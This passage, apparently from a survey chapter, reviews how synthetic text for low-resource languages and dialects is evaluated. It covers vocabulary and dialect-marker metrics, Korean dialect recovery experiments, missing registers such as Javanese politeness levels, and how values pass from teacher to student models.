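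### Vocabulary diversity

The simplest measure is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, a ratio of 0.8. Longer texts repeat more words, which lowers the ratio, so Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, cut all texts to a fixed length before calculating the ratio. They also used distinct-n, the same calculation for sequences of n words.

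Differences in text length can reverse a comparison of two models' vocabulary. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) had two models write Hausa and Fongbe, a language of Benin. The ratio of different words to total words was 0.81 to 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o Mini. But Gemini's answers averaged 18 words in Fongbe and 32 in Hausa, compared with 119 and 155 for GPT-4o Mini. In total, GPT-4o Mini used about three and a half times as many different words as Gemini.

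Results vary even after correcting for text length. In English, *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025) reports that model-written texts have a more varied vocabulary than human ones, averaging 43.0 compared with 38.5 on a measure that uses a sliding window of fixed size. In Aymara and Bemba, *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) reports that model-written texts have a less varied vocabulary than human ones, partly because some of the model output degenerated into repetition.

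A varied vocabulary can also come from the wrong dialect. In *Text Generation in Low-Resource Languages Using Human-Curated Vocabularies*, Sinanta, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 dictionary words and a few sentences by a native speaker, then asked for new text in one of six Southeast Asian languages. For five-word sentences in Javanese, the dictionary words raised the diversity score from 0.30 to 0.73, but speakers' fluency ratings fell from 4.3 to 3.7 out of 5. The dictionary mainly covered the Yogyakarta variety, while the annotator who examined the output spoke the Arekan dialect. In Hitu, a language the models had barely learned, the same method raised fluency from 2.3 to 3.4.

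### Counts of dialect markers

A dialect marker is a form that sets a dialect apart, such as *barsha*, "a lot", in Maghrebi Arabic, or the Egyptian present-tense prefix *bi-*. Zaghouani recommends that community experts approve the list of markers. He also advises developers to check function words and verb forms most closely, because standard forms most often appear there.

In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) counted seven grammatical markers in tweets and in imitations by three older models. The table shows how many sentences per 10,000 contained each of the five most common markers.

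| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual *be* | He be doing too much | 44 | 36 | 4 | 88 |
| No *is* or *are* | Your mama a weight-lifter | 255 | 98 | 254 | 255 |
| *Done* for completed actions | I done lost my wallet | 14 | 13 | 66 | 3 |
| *Ain't* | I ain't doing all that | 242 | 202 | 881 | 116 |
| Multiple negation | I don't never have no problems | 250 | 72 | 267 | 205 |

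The seven features total 808 for people and 1,475 for Llama, so judged by the total alone, Llama's text would look almost twice as dialectal as the real tweets. Nearly all of the excess is *ain't*, while habitual *be* has almost disappeared. A caricature of the dialect can therefore pass a check based on total marker count unless the developer also checks each feature separately.

Frequency alone can be misleading, because a model can use a dialect feature as often as people do but in different contexts. Llama and GPT-4o-mini left out *is* or *are* about as often as people did, but never after *he* or *she*, where people regularly did. The human figures are approximate because the tweets came from accounts likely to use the dialect, not from confirmed speakers.

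Researchers also have to check that the text is in the dialect they asked for. For Arabic, *AL-QASIDA* (2024) introduced a score called ADI2. Alali and Issam explain that it multiplies a text's level of dialect by a classifier's score for the requested dialect, so a text with a dialect level of 0.9 and a score of 0.2 for Tunisian would get 0.18. Almost all the ADI2 scores in *AL-QASIDA* were below 50 percent, mostly because the models answered in Modern Standard Arabic.

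### Similarity to a speaker's own sentence

If a speaker has written a dialect version of a sentence, researchers can measure how closely the machine's version resembles it. A common score is chrF, which works like the chrF++ score described earlier but counts only shared sequences of characters, not words.

When a dialect shares most of its words with the standard, a copy of the standard sentence scores well on text-overlap metrics such as chrF++. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* gives an example for Jeju, an island with a distinctive dialect. A near-copy of the standard sentence scored 67.8, while a version with several dialect forms scored 36.8, though those forms came from outside Jeju.

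The same thing happened on a larger scale across three Korean dialects, where Llama 3.1 had an average similarity score of 69.0 and Gemini 1.5 only 39.5. A developer ranking the models by similarity would have chosen Llama, but a dialect classifier detected the requested dialect in just 3 percent of its output, compared with 93 percent of Gemini's.

The researchers proposed reporting the classifier's figure alongside a second measure, which compares the output's closeness to the speaker's sentence with its closeness to the standard original. A positive score means the output is closer to the speaker's sentence. As with BLEU, a correct dialect form can lose points because the speaker used a different one, a problem that *Vuyko Mistral* raises for Hutsul.

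### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of proportions are. Let P(i) be the share of form i in speakers' text, Q(i) its share in synthetic text, and M(i) the average of the two. Then:

JSD = ½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i) / M(i)]

The result is 0 bits when the proportions are identical and 1 bit when the two texts have no forms in common, as *Is language evolution grinding to a halt?* (2015) explains.

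Suppose speakers have three words for the same thing: a standard word, a regional word and a village word. They use these words 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. In the synthetic text, the shares are 85, 14 and 1 percent.

| Word | Speakers | Synthetic text | Average | Contribution (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 0.016 |
| Regional | 30% | 14% | 22% | 0.021 |
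| Village | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.031 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.068 |

The village word's contribution to the divergence is ½ × 0.10 × log₂(0.10 / 0.055) + ½ × 0.01 × log₂(0.01 / 0.055), or 0.043 − 0.012 = 0.031. This is 45 percent of the total, even though speakers used the word only one time in ten, so the measure is sensitive to the near-loss of a rare form.

The total would also be 0.068 if the village word had instead recovered from 1 to 10 percent, so developers still have to look at the separate shares. Some researchers take the square root, which turns 0.068 into 0.26, so figures from different studies may not be comparable.

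Researchers can judge whether a divergence is large by comparing it with the divergence between two random halves of a single corpus. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports this comparison for four large collections of English text. Halves of the same collection differed by at most 0.0015 bits, while different collections differed by 0.023 to 0.056 bits. Those samples contained billions of words, and chance differences would be much larger in a sample of a few thousand dialect sentences.

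Those figures cover the whole vocabulary, so a difference in topic affects them as much as a difference in dialect. In *Dialectometric analysis of language variation in Twitter*, Donoso and Sánchez (2017) avoided this problem by comparing only words with the same meaning. They chose 89 concepts that people in Spain express in different ways and calculated the divergence between places for each concept. Vocabulary was more uniform across cities, while rural areas kept more local words. But the method needs a lot of text, because only 219,362 of about 11 million tweets contained any of the chosen words.

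### Recovery in five Korean dialects

A developer also needs to know how much a model learns from synthetic dialect compared with real dialect. Han measured this with KoDialectBench, a test of 1,000 items from Korean conversations, with 200 for each of the regions of Gangwon, Gyeongsang, Jeolla, Chungcheong and Jeju. Researchers can get the underlying recordings, but the licence forbids passing them on, so a synthetic substitute would be useful.

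The test has three tasks. In comprehension, the model converts a dialect sentence into standard Korean. In identification, it chooses which of the five regions a sentence comes from. In generation, it converts a standard sentence into the dialect of a given region.

Han compared a base model with two versions of it, one trained on 8,600 real pairs of dialect and standard sentences and the other on 26,600 synthetic examples. The synthetic dialect came from the rule-based converter described earlier, which swaps dialect forms into standard sentences. Han then calculated what share of the improvement from real data the synthetic data had achieved:

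recovery = (synthetic − base) / (real − base)

For comprehension, that is (69.45 − 50.69) / (80.14 − 50.69) = 18.76 / 29.45 = 63.7 percent.

| Task | Score | Base | Synthetic | Real | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | chrF | 50.69 | 69.45 | 80.14 | 63.7% |
| Identifying the region | Percent correct | 24.7 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 91.2% |
| Generation, against human sentences | chrF | 45.19 | 58.97 | 64.21 | 72.4% |

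Recovery is a share of the improvement on a task, so 72.4 percent recovery does not mean that the synthetic data preserved 72.4 percent of the dialect. Recovery also depends on how the task is scored. If comprehension answers count only when they exactly match the human sentence, the synthetic model gets 11.6 percent right, the real-data model gets 24.7 percent right, and recovery falls to about 42 percent.

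The model trained on synthetic data also had three times as many examples as the one trained on real data. When both had 8,600 examples, recovery was 64.2 percent for comprehension, 71.3 percent for region identification and 67.9 percent for generation. The larger synthetic set clearly helped only with region identification, and training on it also took about three times as many steps, so the gain may not come from the extra text.

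These results support using synthetic dialect where real dialect is unavailable. They also show that a developer who tested only whether a model could identify regions would overestimate how well it understood or wrote the dialects.

### A marker list shared by the generator and the scorer

Han also scored generation with lists of dialect markers. The dialectness score was based on how many words in the output carried a known marker, and the region match score on whether the markers belonged to the requested region. Recovery on region match was 119.3 percent, as if the model had learned more from synthetic dialect than from real dialect.

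In all five regions, the converter could produce every marker on the scorer's list. In Jeju, for example, all 12,790 forms on the list were among the converter's 13,913. The synthetic training text therefore contained the kind of words that the scorer counted. When measured against human sentences, no synthetic version did better than real data.

To test the effect of this overlap, Han withheld a fifth of the markers from the converter, trained a new model on 8,600 examples, and scored it only on the withheld markers. The table compares its recovery with that of a model whose converter had the full list.

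| Measure | Full list | A fifth withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Dialectness, withheld markers | 91.8% | 8.1% |
| Region match, withheld markers | 101.9% | 25.6% |
| Comprehension | 64.2% | 67.6% |
| Identifying the region | 71.3% | 73.3% |
| Generation, against human sentences | 67.9% | 70.2% |

The marker scores fell sharply, while the other three scores rose slightly, by no more than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds. The high marker scores had mostly reflected which words were on the converter's list. About a third of the source sentences differed between the two training sets, so the comparison is imperfect, but a separately drawn set with the same markers withheld gave almost the same dialectness figure, 8.4 percent.

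Han also rescored the same model output with many different marker lists. Median dialectness recovery rose from −55 percent, when the converter could write none of the listed forms, to 85 percent, when it could write all of them. The negative figure is unreliable because the real-data model barely outscored the base model on those lists, but the rise came entirely from changing the marker list.

Other studies could have a similar problem. Sinanta and colleagues put dictionary words into the prompt, then count only words from the same dictionary towards their diversity score. *Steering LLMs toward Korean Local Speech* uses the same classifier to trigger a retry when the model misses the dialect and to count the successes. Neither result is necessarily wrong, and Sinanta and colleagues also asked speakers for ratings. Han suggests drawing up scoring lists from an outside source, such as a published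 dialect dictionary.

### The limits of a word list

The converter can't add forms that are missing from its list, which limits how much of a dialect it can preserve. The fall to 8.1 percent shows that the model trained on its output rarely produced those forms either. Han had not used the test sentences to build the list, and 33 to 52 percent of the distinct dialect forms in them were missing from it, depending on the region.

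The dialect markers came from conversation, but the standard sentences that the converter started from were written prose, with few words for it to replace. In a small trial, Han prompted for colloquial sentences instead, which raised the rate at which the rules applied from 39 to 80 percent of the rate in real dialect. Although the sentences then contained more dialect words, the model's comprehension, identification and generation of the dialect against human sentences hardly changed.

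In another comparison, which didn't use marker lists, Han measured how much each model changed a standard sentence when converting it into dialect. The real-data model changed sentences 56 percent as much as human speakers did, and the synthetic model 45 percent as much. People also changed sentences more in some regions than in others. The real-data model reproduced 76 percent of that regional spread, but the synthetic model only 31 percent. This suggests some flattening of regional differences, though the comparison measures only how much the sentences changed, not whether the changes were right.

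Han worked alone, used a single base model and tested only rule-based dialect. A language model that writes dialect freely has no fixed list of rules, so the most it could preserve may be higher or lower. The test items also came from the same collection as the real training data, which favoured the real-data model and may have made recovery look lower than it would be elsewhere. Han did not ask any speakers to judge the output.

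### Speakers' judgments

Speakers can notice what automatic scores miss. Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, asked 76 speakers of Bavarian to rate from 0 to 3 how dialectal ten short answers were. The nine written by GPT-4o-mini averaged 1.1, and the one translated by a person averaged 2.5. GPT-4o-mini had been the best of nine models at writing Bavarian.

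The speakers rated whether they would say such a sentence themselves, and gave the model's answers 1.4 and the human translation only 1.8. People from the translator's region rated the human translation higher. A low rating can therefore mean that a sentence comes from another region, so raters need to come from the area whose dialect the text is supposed to represent.

Asking speakers which of two texts they prefer is easier but less informative. In tests of six English dialects, speakers preferred the output of *DialectLLM* to that of an earlier system in about 99 percent of cases, but this doesn't measure how close either system comes to real speech.

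A language model also cannot simply replace the speakers. When Sinanta and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate fluency on a five-point scale, its scores for Indonesian were almost the same as people's. For Hitu, its scores were 1.2 points too high on average and barely matched the speakers' ranking of the texts. The model was least reliable in the language with the least data, where developers would have the most trouble finding people to check its scores.

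## Registers: which ways of speaking and writing are represented

Speakers who rate synthetic text usually judge whether it is fluent or sounds like their dialect. Text can pass both tests and still cover only a few of the situations in which people use the language. Ten thousand encyclopaedia paragraphs in perfect Sutsilvan would teach a model very little about how speakers scold a child or message a friend.

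The choice of source text limits the range of registers. Developers have translated English educational web pages, German news and European Parliament debates, and have built instructions from Wikipedia articles. Nearly all of this is edited prose or prepared speech on public subjects. Even within Korean, Han's converter had few words to turn into dialect because its source text was written prose.

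Common tests have the same bias. The sentences in FLORES, the translation test used for Kakugo, come from Wikipedia and cover science, geography and current events, according to *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026). A model that could write only encyclopaedia prose might do well on FLORES.

### Assistant prose in English and Czech

Most teacher models have also learned to answer like a helpful assistant, and this style can persist when a developer asks for something else. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres, in English and Czech, and asked them to continue in the same style. It then compared the results with what the human writers had written next.

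They combined counts of grammatical features, 67 in English and 137 in Czech, into a few dimensions of style. Many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, make a text score as more narrative. For each dimension, they calculated:

shift = average difference between human and model continuations / standard error of the difference between the two halves of the human texts

The overall score is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, so a lower score means a closer match to human style.

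In English, the best model, a version of Llama 3.1, differed from the human continuations about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. No model came close to that in Czech, where the best one, Claude 3 Opus, scored close to 40, only slightly better than the worst models in English. The Czech score adds up eight dimensions instead of six, which alone would raise it by only about 15 percent. The two scales also use different features and corpora, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

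Most models changed Czech texts in the same direction. Their continuations were more cohesive and factual, kept more to a single topic and addressed the reader less. On average, the models still reproduced the difference between spontaneous and prepared writing fairly well. The researchers used only written texts, so the result is weak evidence about conversation.

Training a model as an assistant seems to be part of the cause. When Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in English, the instruction-tuned version differed mainly in fiction, while journalism and academic prose were much the same. Base models, which have had pretraining but no instruction tuning, often imitated English style better. The researchers found no base model that worked properly in Czech, so a developer who wanted synthetic Czech had to use a model that already had an assistant's habits.

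The models also had 500 words of human writing to imitate. A developer who supplies only a topic would probably get text further from human style.

### Rewriting translated prompts

Instruction data for smaller languages often starts with questions that English speakers asked an assistant. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting these questions after translation would produce better training data. They took 10,000 real English prompts for each of 12 European languages, including German, Czech, Welsh and Basque.

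Gemma 3 27B rewrote the translated prompts in three ways. In a German example, the original prompt is about Thanksgiving dinner. The "naturalness" rewrite uses the German word *Erntedankfest*, and the answer then lists German dishes instead of American ones. The "cultural" rewrite changes the occasion to Christmas, which matters more in Germany. The "difficulty" rewrite asks for a shopping list for the side dishes.

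The same model answered all the prompts, and the researchers trained a smaller model on each set, along with other instruction data. The last two columns of the table show how often GPT-4.1 preferred each smaller model's answers to those of a model trained on the plain translations.

| Prompts used in training | Maths | Local exams | General knowledge | Translation (0–1) | Preferred, creative writing | Preferred, general tasks |
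|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 56.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% | 0.786 | – | – |
| Natural | 56.5% | 46.9% | 53.1% | 0.791 | 63.8% | 57.7% |
| Cultural | 66.0% | 50.8% | 57.9% | 0.805 | 66.1% | 65.7% |
| Difficult | 65.1% | 51.2% | 54.5% | 0.816 | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| Half cultural, half difficult | 67.3% | 51.8% | 57.2% | 0.810 | 66.9% | 67.7% |

More natural wording improved creative writing but changed the knowledge and maths scores by less than one point. Mora and colleagues conclude that even perfectly translated prompts would have limited use, because their content is less relevant in other cultures. Some of the gain from difficult prompts may come from having more text, since their answers were about twice as long.

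The experiment did not measure register, but its data suggest that better prompts do little to vary the answers. Rewriting the prompts to sound more natural raised their share of distinct word sequences from 0.88 to 0.90, but the share in the answers stayed at 0.77. Rewriting the prompts to be more difficult lowered their share to 0.77, because the rewrites kept adding similar constraints. Developers can widen the range of subjects by rewriting prompts, but the same assistant still writes all the answers.

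The researchers acknowledge that AI judges may favour translationese, and that they could arrange human ratings in only two languages, both with plenty of data. All 12 languages are also standardised and have institutional support, so the gains may not extend to languages that are less standardised or have less support.

### Politeness levels in Javanese

Translation creates another problem when the smaller language requires speakers to choose a level of politeness and the source language does not. More than 98 million people speak Javanese, and they choose words according to the status of the speaker, the listener and anyone they mention. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, distinguish four main levels:

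| Level | "Bring that orange!" | Typical listener |
|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | Nggawaa jeruk kuwi! | An equal or someone of lower status |
| Ngoko Alus | Panjenengan ngampil jeruk kuwi! | Someone of slightly higher status, in informal talk |
| Krama | Sampeyan mbekta jeram menika! | A stranger or someone of higher status |
| Krama Alus | Panjenengan ngampil jeram menika! | Someone of much higher status |

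Javanese has speech levels that depend on who is speaking to whom, and even the word for "orange" changes between them, from *jeruk* to *jeram*. An English sentence may not show which level is appropriate, and Indonesian, the usual source for translation into Javanese, has no comparable system. A translation system still has to use one of the levels. If it always uses the same one, every sentence in the resulting corpus may be correct Javanese, but the other ways of addressing people will be missing.

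The researchers collected 4,024 sentences labelled by level, mainly from a dictionary of Javanese speech levels, and tested seven general-purpose models. The table shows how many sentences two of the models identified correctly at each level, and GPT-4o's BLEU scores for translation.

| Level | Identified by GPT-4o | Identified by Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o, from Indonesian | GPT-4o, into Indonesian |
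|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | 91.1% | 80.0% | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Ngoko Alus | 0% | 43.1% | 14.5 | 30.6 |
| Krama | 26.0% | 10.5% | 14.3 | 33.3 |
| Krama Alus | 82.4% | 83.4% | 15.6 | 27.5 |

Both models did best at the lowest and highest speech levels and tended to miss the levels in between. As with Romansh, GPT-4o translated out of Javanese better than into it. When it wrote Javanese, its score for Ngoko was almost twice its score for any other level.

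In another task, closer to generating synthetic data, the models wrote short conversations for 160 situations, such as a teacher asking a student what he had eaten, and a classifier checked whether each speaker used the right level. The models chose correctly for 41 to 49 percent of the first speakers and 55 to 60 percent of the second. This was hardly better than ignoring status and always writing Ngoko, which was the right choice for 69 of the first speakers (43 percent) and 97 of the second (61 percent). Adding guidelines on when to use each level did not consistently help.

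These models date from 2024, and newer ones may write the polite levels better. *LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) included more recent models, such as Gemini 2.5, in tests of comprehension, reasoning and translation into Indonesian. In Javanese, every model did better on casual than on formal text. There was no consistent pattern in Sundanese or Madurese, two other Indonesian languages with politeness levels, whose speakers use the formal forms more often online.

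The Javanese models drifted towards everyday speech, although Krama is the form people use to show respect. The amount of text again explains this better than prestige does, since even the Javanese Wikipedia is mostly in the casual register. The polite levels were also declining before chatbots became widespread. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) reports that not every Javanese speaker understands Krama and that fewer people can use it. A corpus with little Krama may therefore partly reflect how people now speak, but it would still be a poor guide to how a student should address a teacher.

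Developers can at least detect this problem with simple tools. A small Javanese model that Farhansyah and colleagues trained on their labelled sentences identified the speech level correctly 95.7 percent of the time, and a program that only looked words up in a dictionary was correct 88.4 percent of the time. Developers could use either to reject synthetic conversations in which a student addresses a teacher like a friend.

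### Oral genres

Developers can add a missing politeness level if someone writes examples of it. But a story that people only tell aloud, or the way they bargain at a market, may have no written source. Developers then have no text to translate, and a teacher model's training data probably contains too little of such speech for the model to imitate it.

In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, a conceptual paper about Hakka in Taiwan, Chang (2026) points out that a large corpus can still leave out oral interaction and everyday genres. A rewritten text may keep its facts but lose the kinship terms, polite phrases or storytelling patterns that show how people relate to one another. The paper proposes ways to study this loss but does not measure it in Hakka.

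Recordings do not necessarily fill the gap, because scripture readings and other religious recordings are among the only speech data available for many low-resource languages. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* uses New Testament recordings in 48 languages, with one reader for each. These recordings contain no interruptions, hesitations or answers to a neighbour's questions. Synthetic voices trained on such recordings, like the Bible-trained voices used for Hausa, can read out casual sentences, but their training data contains no casual speech.

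### Scripture and encyclopaedias in authentic corpora

If a language's authentic corpus is mostly scripture, even stiff synthetic text could widen its range of registers. Penedo and colleagues found that in 1,320 of FineWeb2's 1,868 combinations of language and script, more than half the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, mostly the Bible. Some of the Wikipedia articles are themselves machine-made.

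Developers often use the Bible because it exists in more than 2,000 languages, many translations are free to use, and the numbered verses make sentences easy to match across languages, as *Omnilingual MT* (2026) explains. *ConLID* (2025) counts 1,254 languages that have only Bible text in one collection used to train language classifiers. Classifiers often misjudge text unlike their training data, so using them to filter text could keep these languages' corpora narrow even after speakers begin writing online.

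*Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Tangkhul–English* (2026), which describes a translation system for a language of north-eastern India, warns that the vocabulary, register and sentence structure of religious text differ substantially from those of conversation and news. *Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* (2025) presents a collection of 38,578 translated sentences for Guinea-Bissau Creole. The Bible supplied 77 percent of them and Jehovah's Witnesses publications another 18 percent. The remainder included dictionary examples about food, family and work.

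These figures somewhat exaggerate the narrowness, because Penedo and colleagues counted the Witnesses' website as a Bible site, although the Witnesses' publications are less formal than the Bible and also discuss money, transport and relationships. Still, a model trained mainly on such text would have few examples of recipes, complaints or jokes.

Synthetic data can cover everyday subjects. Sinanta and colleagues asked their models to write about topics such as food, pets and gaming. Speakers of Minangkabau, an Indonesian language with little data, rated the resulting paragraphs 3.9 out of 5 for fluency. But a paragraph about pets can still sound like an encyclopaedia, and the raters did not judge whether the style suited a situation. One speaker per language wrote all the examples for the models to follow, so that person's habits may also have limited the range of styles.

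The case for synthetic text is therefore strongest in languages with little written text besides scripture. It is weaker in a medium-resource language such as Czech, which already has human writing in many genres. In such a language, large amounts of assistant prose could make existing registers a smaller share of the training data.

To settle the question for a particular language, researchers would need a sample of how its speakers talk and write in different situations. They could compare the mix of registers in that sample with the mix in the authentic corpus, before and after adding synthetic text. They would then train three otherwise identical models:

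- one on the existing authentic corpus;
- one on that corpus plus synthetic text in the missing registers;
- one on that corpus plus the same amount of new human text in those registers.

Speakers could judge whether each model's writing suited the situation, both in the missing registers and in those the original corpus covered. If the second model did better than the first in the missing registers and no worse in the others, the synthetic text would have widened the model's range. Comparing the second model with the third would show how much of the possible improvement the synthetic text had achieved.

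No one appears to have run this experiment. Milička and colleagues compared human and model writing by genre but did not train models on the results. Farhansyah and colleagues compared the politeness levels in ten Javanese corpora using entropy, a measure that is 0 when every sentence has the same level and 2 when all four levels are equally common. Their own corpus scored 1.88, the highest of the ten, but this does not show that it matches actual use, since people may not use the four levels equally often. Javanese would be a practical language to start with because a classifier for its politeness levels already exists. Researchers would still have to record enough daily conversation to find out how often speakers use each level.

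## Values carried by synthetic data

Values concern what people consider good, right or owed to one another. A model can address a Javanese grandmother at the right level of politeness and still give her advice she finds shameful. When a teacher model generates training text about family, work or religion, the text reflects some position, even if only a neutral one. Experiments in English show that a student model trained on such text reproduces these positions. In smaller languages, researchers have mostly tested models on facts about a culture, so there is much less evidence about values.

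### How values pass from teacher to student

Suppose a teacher model writes conversations in a small language, and one of them is about a man whose widowed mother wants to live with him. Values can enter the training data in several ways:

- **Choice of topics.** When the teacher model also proposes the situations, as in the pipeline of Devine and colleagues, it might come up with job interviews and gym routines but never a dispute over bridewealth.
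- **Advice.** The answer may encourage the man to protect his privacy, or to make room for his mother because a son owes her that.
- **Refusals.** If the mother also wants him to marry within his caste, the teacher model may decline to advise him. The student model then learns to avoid the subject.
- **Assumptions.** The answer may take for granted a household of two parents and their children, a state pension, or a court that ignores religious law.
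- **Preference labels.** A judge model may score the answer about privacy above the answer about duty.

Assumptions about law are the easiest to check. *WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025) describes ChatGPT getting the permit rules wrong in response to a question about extending a balcony in Thailand. On the paper's Thai test, Gemini 2.0 answered 89 percent of medical questions correctly but 72 percent of legal ones.

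Translated text can keep the assumptions of the original even when the translation is good. In *Bridging the Gap*, Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues had people translate Winogrande, an English test of everyday reasoning, into eight African languages. Two evaluators per language then judged whether a typical native speaker might find each sentence strange, incoherent or disrespectful. They marked 20.6 percent of the items as culturally inappropriate despite an adequate translation. An item counted if either evaluator had doubts, so the figure includes uncertain cases. One English sentence, about two women who disagree over a song called "Sandstorm", is harmless but would puzzle many people.

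### Where a model gets its opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' positions during training on English data. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, drawn from prompts by people in 75 countries. A model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic. The average of these probabilities was the model's value on that topic, and the change during training was its drift:

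drift = probability of a stance after training − probability before training

One study compared two instruction datasets, WildChat and Alpaca. A machine wrote the answers in both, but WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, while Alpaca is synthetic. Among examples related to the study's test topics, 72.3 percent in WildChat were neutral, while 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

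A small Llama model trained on WildChat became much more neutral about immigration (a drift of 0.38), and the drift came close to its peak within the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca hardly became more neutral (0.01) but became more supportive (0.15). Developers made these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions on immigration. Some of the support may be agreeableness, which is common in synthetic instruction data, but a user would still get a different answer.

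Preference tuning with two popular datasets changed the models' positions less. The preferred and rejected answers usually took the same position and differed in length or tone. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although on climate change, support rose by 0.20 with one training method and 0.27 with another. They then built 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite positions. When the supportive answers were preferred, a method called DPO shifted positions by 0.53 towards supporting immigration, while another, PPO, produced no shift.

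These results suggest that developers working with a small language should first check who wrote the answers in the instruction data. Preference labels matter most when judges regularly choose between opposing positions.

### Knowledge and values

A model may be able to explain every festival in a region but not what people there think they owe their parents. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) separates knowledge of a culture from preferences, social dynamics and bias. One of its examples, a request to explain the festival of Baisakh Purnima, calls for knowledge. Another, in which a British user hates the vote for Brexit and asks what the model thinks, involves a preference.

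They had a model label 5.6 million training examples with these categories.

| Dataset | Use | Examples with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci | Instruction tuning, partly synthetic | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference tuning, with AI ratings | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
| Aya | Instruction tuning, written by speakers | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference tuning, from a multilingual community | 50.3% |

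Sahu and colleagues conclude that cultural content shrinks after pretraining. Their comparison exaggerates the drop, because they labelled whole web pages in CulturaX, the pretraining dataset, but only the prompts in the post-training datasets, and a long page is more likely to mention something cultural. Comparisons among the post-training datasets are more reliable. The two that people wrote for a multilingual community contain far more cultural content than the three in common use, which are mostly about maths, code and general tasks.

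Most of the cultural content in every dataset was knowledge or passing references to things like food and holidays. Sahu and colleagues think this helps explain why models do better on cultural trivia than on tests of preferences and social dynamics. Their labels are rough because human annotators often disagreed about what counted as culture.

Social norms are also harder to find in writing. For *CARE* (2025), Guo, Naous and colleagues collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Native speakers said they knew the answers to 87 to 100 percent of the questions about social norms but only 17 to 70 percent of those about particular foods, places and other cultural items. Web pages showed the opposite pattern, with the best of the top ten Google results scoring 2.3 to 2.7 out of 10 on norms and 3.4 to 5.9 on cultural items. People seldom write down what everyone around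 them already knows, so a teacher model that relies on web text will tend to learn about cultural items such as festivals before it learns about norms such as social duties.

### Comparing models with surveys

Researchers most often measure a model's values by giving it questions from an opinion survey and comparing its answers with people's. Many use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in nearly 100 countries about religion, family, politics and ethics since 1981.

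Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, used 94 of its questions in 21 pairs of a country and a language, such as Kenya and Swahili. They told the model to answer as a citizen of the country and compared its average answer over three runs with the survey average. An answer counted as an error if:

|model's answer − survey average| / survey average ≥ 0.5

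If Kenyans averaged 8 out of 10 on whether having children is a duty to society, a model's answer of 4 would count as an error. The rule is stricter at the low end of the scale. When the survey average is 2, a miss of 1 point is an error, but when it is 8, the model can miss by almost 4 points.

The number of websites in a language, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 72 percent of the variance in GPT-4-turbo's error rate and 44 percent in GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the fewest resources as in those with the most. The gap between smaller and larger languages was narrower in GPT-4o than in GPT-4-turbo, partly because GPT-4o did worse in some larger languages, including American English.

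These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they are only correlations. Countries whose languages have few websites also differ from the others in wealth, religion and political freedom. Translating the survey also added some noise. The English question is whether children suffer when a mother works for pay, but the Vietnamese question is about a mother who spends too much time working.

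Naming a country in the prompt is a simple remedy for Western bias in a model's answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises a test in which GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reflected Western European values by default. Naming the country brought their answers closer to the survey results in over 70 percent of countries. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) reviews tests based on Geert Hofstede's questionnaire, which scores countries on dimensions such as individualism. Those tests also found a Western bias, and one study found that models recognised differences between countries but seldom adjusted their answers to them.

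More recent work does not fill the gap for smaller languages. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tests whether naming a country brings the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models closer to that country's survey responses. It uses 101 questions but only seven languages, all among the most widely spoken. Other researchers are writing tests for particular countries. *Pancasila-Dilemmas* (2026) poses moral dilemmas grounded in the founding principles of the Indonesian state, and *LKValues* (2026) aims to align models with the values of Sri Lankan society. Such dilemmas resemble people's requests to chatbots for advice more closely than quiz questions about festivals do.

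### Translated and native training data

To find out whether translated training data changes a model's values, researchers would have to compare it with data written by speakers of the language. The closest experiments mostly measure knowledge.

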